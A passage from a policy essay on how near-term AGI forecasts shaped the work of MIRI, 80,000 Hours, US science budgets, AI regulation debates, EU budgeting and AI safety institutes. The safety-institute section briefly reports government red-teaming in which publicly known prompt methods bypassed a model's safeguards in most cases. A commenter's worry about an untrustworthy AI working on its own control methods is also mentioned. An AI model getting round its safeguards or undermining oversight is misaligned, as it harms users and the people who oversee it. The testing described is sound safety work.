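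The forecast was only part of MIRI's reason for moving from research to policy. In December 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Soares wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI (2024) dates the first reductions in alignment research to around that time. In 2023, MIRI's leaders also found that politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than the leaders had expected. But if MIRI had expected AGI in fifty years, slow progress would not have been a reason to abandon the field, because it could have replaced the failed programme with another, as it had done before. The belief that AGI was near therefore probably passes the fourth test for the move to policy, though not for the end of the 2017 programme.

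MIRI's timelines were not especially short, but its researchers expected alignment to take longer than AGI. In a poll of most of them in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would take nine years, and the mean was 14.6. One employee published a dissent alongside the strategy update, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that technical work could support regulation, for example by developing safety standards.

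None of this was deferral. MIRI thought the results would come too late, as Ord did about another book.

80,000 Hours, which researches and recommends careers that do good, narrowed its work in spring 2025. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but also covered many others. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) told readers not to expect new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, and said 80,000 Hours would do little or no research into careers in other fields. The organisation kept its old articles online and continued to list other jobs, but more selectively. In a later review, it reported that it had also launched a video programme and restarted its headhunting service.

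In the original announcement, 80,000 Hours called it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030. It also thought there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms took shape. Many of its staff already considered AI their most important subject, so the organisation would probably have given AI more attention anyway. The forecast better explains how much other work it gave up than why it gave AI more attention.

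After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed its wording on when AGI might arrive from "by 2030" to "within the next decade". It explained that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and gave neither period more than a 50% chance. It did not resume the work it had stopped, but the change in forecast was small, and AGI within ten years might justify the same focus. If the forecast moved to 2050 and the organisation still changed nothing, that would be stronger evidence that its forecast was not driving its decisions.

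80,000 Hours called its decision a bet and admitted that other problems would get less attention. It named organisations that still advised people on some of them, and suggested that someone start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. A small nonprofit can leave a field to others in this way, but there may be nobody of comparable size to replace a national science agency that withdraws.

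### US science budgets

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the basic research at American universities, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the government's main funder of medical research. For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half, to about $3.9 billion, and NIH by about 40%, to about $27.5 billion. Congress refused and gave NSF about $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before. It slightly increased NIH's budget.

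House appropriators backed a 20% cut to NSF for 2027, while senators proposed a modest increase, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives the Senate figure as $8.8 billion and lists AI among the fields in which the committee wants the country to stay ahead. The Senate also proposed an extra $500 million for NIH, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences newsletter *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). In early December 2026 neither agency had a final budget for 2027, and their temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December.

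The White House has tried to protect AI from the cuts. Its 2026 budget request kept funding for AI and quantum information research level but cut climate research, social science and other fields. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science, including research awards, datasets and facilities. He also said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The $5 billion will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so some of it may displace other research.

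Kovac's account of the hearing contains no claim that AI will replace scientists. When members of Congress asked about cuts to NSF grants, Kratsios said the agency had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds, and he complained that fewer grants aimed at groundbreaking ideas. In its 2026 request, the government described much of the research it wanted to cut as wasteful or ideological. Critics infer that officials expected AI to do the work instead. Cutting science while spending billions on AI does appear to fit the AI Now Institute's earlier warning that belief in AGI could make federal science funding seem unnecessary, but paying scientists to use AI does not imply an expectation of managing without them.

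The pattern of cuts inside NSF also fits the inference badly. Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, found in *IMHO* (2026) that its six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%, between fiscal 2024 and 2026, although the research account totalled $7,176.5 million in both years. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. Social sciences lost 40%, biology 27%, geosciences 22% and engineering 17%. Since all four lost more than 16%, the other two, which cover computing and the mathematical and physical sciences, must together have lost less than that.

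The deep cuts to social science and geosciences fit the administration's hostility to social and climate research much better than they fit a plan to replace scientists with AI. Officials with such a plan would more plausibly have started with mathematics and computing, where AI has had some of its greatest successes and much of the work needs no laboratory, than with fields that rely on samples AI cannot collect. Computing also lost more than 5%, even though it includes much of NSF's AI research, so the agency did not protect everything connected with AI.

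The directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which turns research into products, grew by 46% to $901 million. This growth is a poor measure of AI spending, because the directorate covers many technologies and the law required 41% of its 2025 budget to go to small businesses. Its gain was only about a third of what the traditional directorates lost.

Political control is a better-documented motive, as it was for the staff cuts under DOGE, and none of the disputes described here depends on when AGI will arrive. The White House budget office has proposed rules that would let political appointees, rather than scientists who review proposals, decide which research gets federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected, and Congress has blocked the rules until 11 December. Roll Call's *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking* (2026) reports that senators from both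 parties were drafting language to keep White House politics out of NIH grants. Widder argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that NSF's standing in the executive branch has collapsed, while the congressional committees that fund it have kept defending it.

### Mathematicians who may leave

A field can also lose researchers because they expect AI to take over their work, even if nobody cuts its budget. Mathematics is an obvious candidate. In May 2026 an AI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

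Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October. The 268 respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, and about 85% were graduate students. When asked how their probability of staying in academic mathematics had changed "over the last couple of months", 69.9% said it had fallen. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts, so the share might be higher now.

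Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. They asked people they worked with to pass it on, and it spread through departmental email lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to reply. The question recorded only the direction of the change, so a student whose chance of staying had fallen from 95% to 90% counted the same as one whose chance had fallen from 80% to 10%. It also didn't ask for a reason. AI is the most likely reason, given the survey's topic, but most respondents were in the United States, where NSF's budget was also in doubt.

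The survey covers individuals' expectations, so it cannot show that any university or funder has cut a post because of AI. Some respondents feared this would happen. One worried about AI "as a justification for hiring less tenure-track faculty" and for spending less public money on mathematics. Another imagined an administrator choosing between a postdoc costing $40,000 a year and $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor, and did not trust the administrator to choose well. A third thought it just as plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI's output.

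Institutions should still take the result seriously, because a department can shrink without anyone deciding to shrink it. If enough students leave, it will have fewer good candidates to hire, whatever its budget. An official could then cite the falling numbers as evidence that the field needs less money.

### Starting work for AI to finish

MIRI gave up on agent foundations because it doubted that people could get results in time. Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reached the opposite conclusion about the field in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). He argues that research that would take people decades can be worth starting even if AGI is only a few years away, because AIs could continue it.

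Those AI researchers will need directions, and people can give better directions about research they already partly understand. Even a very incomplete theory lets somebody ask an AI to develop it. If nobody has done the early work, people will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This argument applies even if AGI arrives soon.

In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one reader said that agent foundations should be ready for a period of AI-assisted research. The reader at first thought MIRI was making a serious mistake by dropping its agent foundations team. After talking to the team's members, the reader decided that they would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their own agenda without depending on leaders who had lost hope in their work.

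The labour that people save a future AI is probably the smaller part of the benefit. If they complete h years of work before the AI arrives, and the AI then works k times as fast as they do, they save it h/k years. Five years of human work would save an AI that is 20 times as fast only three months. Learning which approach to take could save much more. Suppose there are two approaches, only one of which works, and the AI would need two years to discover that it had chosen the wrong one. If it chose at random, it would lose a year on average. People who had ruled out the bad approach beforehand would save that year. (An AI with plenty of computing power could try both at once, which would reduce the benefit.)

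Nesov's argument works only if AI systems take up the research. One commenter thought the leaders of AI companies would decide what their AI researchers studied, so people working on neglected theories should concentrate on making those theories credible to the leaders. Another replied that anyone with access to a good public model could set it to work on whatever they liked. The mathematicians' survey gives this reply some support, since 62% of the respondents who described how they paid for an AI subscription paid for it themselves. But unequal access to computing power was among respondents' most widely shared concerns, whatever their general opinion of AI. A theory may need a company's help to survive if developing it takes thousands of AI agents rather than a few good conversations with a model.

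A funder also has to consider what else the money could fund. A commenter accepted that giving an AI a half-finished paper would be better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still cut the usefulness of long research by a factor of ten. Researchers who spend the next three years on theory cannot spend them testing current AI systems or helping governments write policy. Nesov shows that long research keeps some of its value when timelines are short, but does not show that it is the best use of the time. MIRI's leaders could accept his argument and still prefer to spend their money on policy.

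The same commenter suspected motivated reasoning, since people who enjoy theory would like to hear that it remains useful. That is a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but it does not show that it is wrong. A more specific worry was that human researchers might have started in the wrong direction and that their work could then mislead the AI. Researchers can reduce this risk by recording their doubts and failed attempts as well as their favourite ideas.

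Another commenter dismissed the argument as "cope", partly because the AI doing the research might be untrustworthy. This objection is strongest in alignment, where a system with bad aims would be working on the methods meant to control it. It is weaker in a field such as ageing research. A different commenter observed that much of the work there is collecting data about very slow processes, and that more years of data would make it easier for AI to continue. By this reasoning, NSF's cuts to biology and geosciences are especially unfortunate, since many projects in those fields also depend on long records.

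One commenter suggested delaying projects that mostly require engineering until AI makes engineering cheap. These projects most resemble the long calculations in the waiting formula, because people already know what they want to build and delay does little harm.

### People who can judge the results

Research programmes train people as well as producing results, and some of those people will have to evaluate AI output. The mathematician Pavel Etingof made this the main principle of his advice to students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026, telling them to "keep abreast of the math in anything you discuss with AI" and to check any AI output they used in a paper (Etingof, 2026).

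Mathematics needs human checkers less than most subjects, because a computer can verify a proof once somebody has written it in a suitable formal language. But someone still has to understand the theorem and judge whether it answers the original question. One respondent to the mathematicians' survey described an AI-generated paper that was highly relevant to the respondent's project. The writing was so dense that the respondent couldn't understand the statement of the main theorem, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly. The project had been stuck for several weeks.

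In most other sciences, no program can certify that a result is correct. A biologist who reads an AI's analysis of a drug trial needs to know how such trials go wrong, for example when the sickest patients drop out. People learn this largely by running studies and making mistakes. AI may become very good at checking research, but whoever relies on it will want an independent way to tell whether its checks can be trusted.

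Replacing mathematicians would take years. A PhD in mathematics usually takes five or six years, so a department that stopped admitting students in 2026 would start to run out of new graduates around 2032. Older mathematicians could evaluate AI's work for some time after that, but as they gradually retired, fewer people would remain to teach a new generation if the department resumed admissions. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) welcomes AI as a fantastic tool but asks how mathematicians will protect what needs protecting before it "gets irreversibly destroyed".

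Keeping the training may mean paying people to do work that AI could do faster, which a funder who paid only for results would not do. Another respondent's first paper began when an older graduate student needed help with some simple but tedious calculations. AI could easily do them today, but they gave the respondent a research project and a mentor for the rest of the PhD. The respondent wants mathematicians to keep giving students such problems even when ChatGPT could solve them.

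## Holding back rules and keeping budgets open

Laws take years to write, so a government that expects AGI soon may have to draft rules before anyone knows what they will apply to. Dean Ball considers this a good reason to wait. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, similarly concluded that if AI is changing this fast, the European Union should commit less of its budget years in advance. In Washington, Republicans tried to stop the states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Their plan somewhat resembles Ball's argument, but they gave mostly different reasons.

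### Ball's case for waiting

In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, and thought it might take only five to ten. He still opposed most proposals for regulating AI, mainly because early rules tend to set the direction for later ones.

Ball's example is open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change. If a few AI companies become enormously rich, widespread access to good models might stop them from dominating everyone else, and a law aimed at some other danger could accidentally destroy that access. Ball admits that open-source AI might also turn out to be terrible, but he doesn't want a law to settle the question before anyone knows the answer.

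The technology may also change in ways that matter for regulation. Models in 2025 could not easily learn a new skill on the job, such as operating an unfamiliar construction machine. Developers might solve this by giving models a vast working memory or by finding a way for them to update themselves continuously. Ball thinks the first solution would hardly change how governments should oversee AI, while the second would create a different set of risks. For instance, a safety test before release would reveal much less about a model that kept changing afterwards.

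Ball particularly dislikes rules that single out models by the computing power used to train them. A common threshold is 10^26 operations. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. After t years, a model that once needed 10^26 operations needs only

10^26 × 2^(−t).

After three years, a developer could need only an eighth of the threshold to match the models that worried legislators, and could release such a model without falling under the law. According to Wiblin, who conducted the interview, Ball would rather select companies by their research spending, which they track accurately because it is tax-deductible. Legislators could also let an agency revise the threshold each year.

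Ball's most ambitious argument is that AGI will change government itself. He asks why anyone would stretch ageing institutions to govern AGI when much better designs may soon be possible. This is deferral in the strict sense, because he is waiting partly for institutions that only AI would make feasible. The argument is less persuasive than his others, because existing institutions will have to deal with whatever happens before new ones exist, and only they have the authority to create replacements.

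Ball also worries that a regulator might act outside its original purpose. If a state created an office to prevent AI-assisted pandemics, a teachers' union might press it to protect classroom jobs instead. He sees this kind of politics in Nevada and Illinois laws that bar chatbots from providing mental health services, though such laws may also protect patients.

All this rests on a view about how sure people should be before they impose their forecasts on others. Ball is willing to bet on his own forecast in financial markets, but he does not think being 60% or 70% confident in a vision of the future is enough for a policy that affects millions of people.

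### Why he supported a California law

In 2024, Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. He thought its liability provisions were premature, and titled his first article about it "California's effort to strangle AI". Late amendments brought him closer to supporting the bill. Within about a month of those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and Ball concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was close. In 2025 he supported SB 53, a milder successor that requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

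A shorter timeline therefore made Ball more willing to regulate. If he had been using AGI only as an excuse to oppose rules, a model like o1-preview would have strengthened that excuse rather than changed his mind. After making these arguments, he joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

Ball also supports acting against some dangers before they arrive. Mathematicians already know roughly how a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so governments can set standards for new encryption now. He sees similar opportunities in biosecurity and cybersecurity, although the problems there are less precisely defined.

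Ball points out that no catastrophe has occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. That was a fair observation in 2025, but it is weak evidence that waiting was right, because a rule against rare disasters will usually look unnecessary after a year.

### Rules that come too late

Rob Wiblin objected in the interview that a government that waits for a clear view of the danger may miss the deadline. He also doubted that a clear view would ever come, since AI keeps changing. Passing a rule early would at least let officials see how it works and improve it, as software companies do with their products.

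Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

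A simple condition captures the dispute. Let W be the warning time, from the first convincing evidence of a danger to the first serious harm, and let L be the time it takes to pass a rule and put it into force. Waiting for evidence is safe only if

W > L.

SB 53 gives some idea of L. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the law took effect nearly 16 months later, in January 2026. SB 53 is a modest disclosure law, and California's legislators had already spent much of 2024 debating its predecessor. A law requiring a new agency would presumably take longer.

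Faster AI progress shortens W but does not make legislators quicker. It also makes Ball's worry more serious, because the technology will be less familiar by the time a rule drafted today applies. A government that believes AGI is near therefore cannot decide from that belief alone whether to regulate now or wait, but it does have a reason to reduce L. For example, it could first pass the parts of a law that depend least on the technology, such as reporting duties and inspection powers, and leave technical standards until later.

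Amodei's record is closer to Ball's than the Treebeard comparison suggests. In 2023 and 2024 he thought detailed legislation would probably miss the real risks, and in 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws, including SB 53. He says there is now evidence of such risks, citing the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in computer systems. He wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, and he wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. He thinks stricter controls, like those on nuclear materials, should wait until AI looks that dangerous.

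Amodei has a commercial interest in compulsory testing, since a large company can afford it more easily than a small rival can. That is a reason to examine the details of his proposal, but it doesn't affect the point about timing.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a budget text that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. The Markup (2025) reported that he said this was necessary to resolve a patchwork of state rules, and that lawmakers in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year. His committee approved the budget bill 30 to 24, along party lines.

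*US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) traces the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. In May 2024 Thierer called for a "learning period" that would limit new federal AI mandates as well as state laws. The phrase resembles Ball's case for learning what AI is before regulating it, but Thierer's concern was that more than 700 legislative proposals threatened to drown innovation in red tape. He cited a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes as precedent.

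Senator Ted Cruz, the plan's most prominent supporter in the Senate, cited the same precedent and credited the tax moratorium with helping electronic commerce flourish. He called it a ten-year moratorium, though Congress first enacted it for three years and then kept extending it. The analogy with online shopping does not depend on AI being anywhere near human ability. Jay Obernolte, a Republican on the House committee, defended the proposal by arguing that Congress, not the states, should write the rules, and added that "no one wants this to go on for ten years".

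Supporters also cited foreign competition. House Republicans worried that foreign governments were already setting the global rules for AI, according to The Washington Times (2025). Cruz said that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. This argument works just as well if AI is merely an important industry with military uses, though some supporters may have seen the competition with China as a race to AGI.

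Amodei, who opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, made the clearest appeal to imminent, world-changing AI. In a June 2025 New York Times article, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years*, he wrote that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He therefore considered the ban far too blunt, especially without a federal plan to replace the state laws.

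Most other opponents talked about harms that were already happening. *AI Civil Rights Act*, a Senate speech of 3 June printed in the Congressional Record under Merkley's name (2025), warned that the ban could block state action against biased hiring tools and algorithms that unjustly deny medical care. The speaker mentioned letters of protest from 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, and 40 state attorneys general.

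The Senate version required states to accept a moratorium as a condition for funds from a federal broadband programme, according to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, tried to agree on a five-year version, but their deal collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

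The Senate vote margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, cites a Politico report that a visibly frustrated Cruz himself urged senators to remove the provision. Blackburn (2025), in *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed protections for children and creators, but not to federal law overriding state law.

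### The executive order

Congress again failed to pass a moratorium that autumn, and a draft executive order on the same subject leaked on 20 November, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December. It orders the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it tells the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money, but the order does not itself cancel any state law.

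Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, but told them to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety. That exemption answers part of Blackburn's objection.

The order opens by describing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. It then complains that 50 different sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some reach beyond the state's borders. It never mentions AGI. The closest it comes to a forecast is the remark that "we remain in the earliest days of this technological revolution", which suggests that large changes are coming but gives no date.

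Imminent AGI therefore fails the third test for both measures, since it was not among the main reasons given. It probably fails the fourth as well. A company would object to following 50 sets of rules, and a politician would want to beat China in an important industry, whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2060. Some people in the White House did expect very powerful AI soon, and Ball had worked there for five months in 2025. But even Ball said his interest in federal preemption had much more to do with occupational licensing and other rules that protect human jobs than with laws like SB 53.

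### "Already next year"

The EU plans its spending in seven-year budgets, and the next one will run from 2028 to 2034. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, delivered on 20 May, the European Commission's president put a date on AI's progress and argued that the current budget was too rigid (von der Leyen, 2025). Officials had designed it in 2019 and 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and had allocated 90% of the money from the start. Less than 4% was flexible.

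AI was one of her examples. When negotiators agreed the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but now "we expect this to happen already next year". She said nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, so that budget would "need to respond fast". Her next examples were storms, floods and heatwaves, which are also hard to predict.

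The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission what evidence the forecast was based on. About three months later, the Commission replied that it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature. It named four experts, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia run companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI. The fourth, Yoshua Bengio, is a professor in Montreal who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

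On 10 November, more than 70 scientists published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement, and soon more than 200 had signed. The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the letter's opening. The signatories called her sources "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They named the three executives but not Bengio, whose presence among her sources weakens the charge that the Commission had listened only to people with a commercial interest. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, they also feared that repeating such claims would make it harder for Commission staff to judge AI companies impartially when regulating them and buying from them.

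The signatories had a good case that the evidence was weak. The views of four prominent people are a poor substitute for a survey, and the older estimate of "around 2050" was close to 2047, the median date AI researchers gave in 2023 for machines outperforming people at every task. But outperforming people at every task is a much harder milestone than "approaching human reasoning", a phrase loose enough to fit almost any date. The signatories also claimed that no data supported the view that human-level reasoning would arrive soon, which looks less convincing after AI's mathematical results in 2026.

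A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was only observing that progress had outpaced older forecasts, not predicting human-level AI in the following year. The spokesperson told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that planning should therefore stay flexible: "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios" (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*).

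This argument is better than the one in the speech, and it doesn't depend on a date. A flexible budget makes sense whether someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance or a 60% chance. Uncertainty about the date is a better reason for flexibility than a confident forecast, because an official who knew that AI would reach human reasoning in 2026 could have planned for it.

The ICCL then complained to the European Ombudsman after finding that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The Commission responded that its staff used AI with human oversight. The incident weakened the Commission's claim to have checked its evidence carefully, though it has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

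### What the forecast changed in Brussels

The Commission had already mentioned AGI in its AI Continent Action Plan, published in April 2025, a month before the speech. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the plan anticipated that the next generation of frontier models could bring a leap towards AGI "matching human capabilities". The Commission wanted to build very large computing centres, called gigafactories, and to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

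Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that the plan turned the technology industry's speculation into policy. The passage on AGI shows that the expectation was among the stated reasons, so the plan passes the third test. It is less clear whether it passes the fourth. Von der Leyen had announced €20 billion for gigafactories in February, and the EU wanted its own computing power so that it would depend less on American companies. A belief in AGI may have made the centres larger or more urgent, but Europe would probably have wanted some of them anyway.

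Some of Shrishak and Birhane's other examples concern AI that already exists. They criticise the Commission's "AI first" policy, which encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions, and an internal chatbot project that will cost about €7 million over three years. These may be bad ideas, but the Commission could pursue both without expecting AGI.

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034. In *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, she called it "more strategic, more flexible, more transparent". Euronews (2025) reported that her first term had strongly shaped the proposal. During that term she had to find money for the pandemic, the energy crisis and the war in Ukraine, which gave her ample reason to want a flexible budget even without any forecast about AI. The proposal still needed the agreement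 of the member states and the European Parliament, so it did not immediately free up any money.

The dates also make it doubtful that officials expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, since a budget starting in 2028 would have been a very slow response. Officials who expected this might have sought emergency changes to the existing budget, or at least tried to find out how governments should prepare. At the end of 2025, Negele and colleagues found that EU institutions had limited awareness of progress at the leading AI companies, and that the institutions' strategies were too poorly integrated to deal with AGI. They urged von der Leyen to commission a report on how to prepare.

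### The delay to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies in stages, and its obligations for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these obligations. Its main stated reason was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply with them were not ready. It also presented the change as part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules and reduce costs for business. It did not justify the delay by saying that AGI was near or that AI would soon make the rules obsolete.

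Opponents did not attribute the delay to AGI either. In July 2025, campaigners used EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) to warn against a "stop the clock" delay, which they blamed on a growing trend towards deregulation. Amnesty International objected in its *Open Letter*, written during the 2026 negotiations, that the Commission's proposal went far beyond the "technical changes" it was supposed to make.

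Waiting for a late standard has an end date, at least in principle, because companies can comply once the standard exists. Ball's reason for waiting has no such date, because AI may never stop changing. The Commission also didn't postpone the rules his argument would suggest. It delayed rules for software that ranks job applicants, which is fairly familiar, but left in place the Act's main obligations for the most advanced general-purpose models, whose future is the hardest to predict. In July 2026 Brussels set up a team of 38 officials in response to AI's growing risks, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

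## Building new institutions before AGI arrives

Within a year, the EU both moved to postpone some of its AI rules and set up a new team of officials to deal with AI's risks. The two decisions are compatible because people who understand advanced models are useful whatever the rules end up requiring. Britain and the United States had begun building such expertise in 2023. In 2026, AI company employees, the head of Anthropic and members of Congress called for much stronger institutions, partly because they feared little time was left.

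### The case for starting now

New institutions take a long time to become useful. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. It opened in 1957, and the treaty that brought most countries' nuclear work under its inspectors came into force only in 1970. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and having no idea what Dafoe meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them.

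The need for an institution could arise much faster. Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI's timing will probably last until the events begin, when governments will have time only for crude responses. If a company discovers that its new model can break into hospital networks and says it has fixed the problem, a government with experienced testers can check the fix, while one with no experts of its own can only ban the model or take the company's word.

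Suppose a safety agency needs 100 specialists and can hire and train 25 a year. If the government founds it only after a warning, one year before the danger arrives, it will have 25 specialists by then, all of them new. If the agency already had 40 when the warning came, it would have 65, and the original staff would know whom to hire.

Much of the work is worthwhile even if AGI is decades away, because today's models already need testing. Britain's first commitment was £100 million, less than 0.01% of annual government spending. If AGI arrives in 2050, Britain will have spent some of that money earlier than it needed to. Being unprepared if AGI arrives in 2028 could be a far worse mistake. The argument is weaker for big projects that depend on a particular forecast, as the US government's Strategic Computing programme did in the 1980s.

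### Safety institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. When the investor Ian Hogarth took charge of it that June, the responsible department had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced models. In November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute's mission, according to the government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid progress in AI. This mission did not depend on AGI arriving by a particular date.

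The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Its staff give a model tasks of increasing difficulty, often with software tools, and record how far it gets. They also try to bypass its safeguards with prompts. In November 2024, the British and American institutes published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that publicly known methods bypassed the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The British institute was not set up as a regulator, and companies gave it access voluntarily.

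In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal uses of AI. The institute had already mostly tested for dangerous abilities, so its work changed little.

The American institute has had a harder time. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Buchanan described it as a foundation for technology still to come, which fits a belief that powerful AI was near, and that belief was among the reasons for building it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept testing for cyber and biological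 risks, and also examined foreign models.

The centre has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

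The new name is poor evidence that officials think superintelligence has arrived, because the president chose the term before anyone had written the definition. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence before 2030, said in August that it definitely did not exist yet.

CAISI's independence and capacity matter more than its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. By November, the White House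 had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Closer ties to the White House could help the centre get its warnings heard, but could also make it harder to publish an unwelcome result about a model the administration wants to promote. A government gains little from starting early if its testers later leave or cannot speak freely.

The White House has meanwhile set up faster, less formal arrangements. In August 2026 it finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not made the framework public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Trump announced a task force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,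 chairs it.

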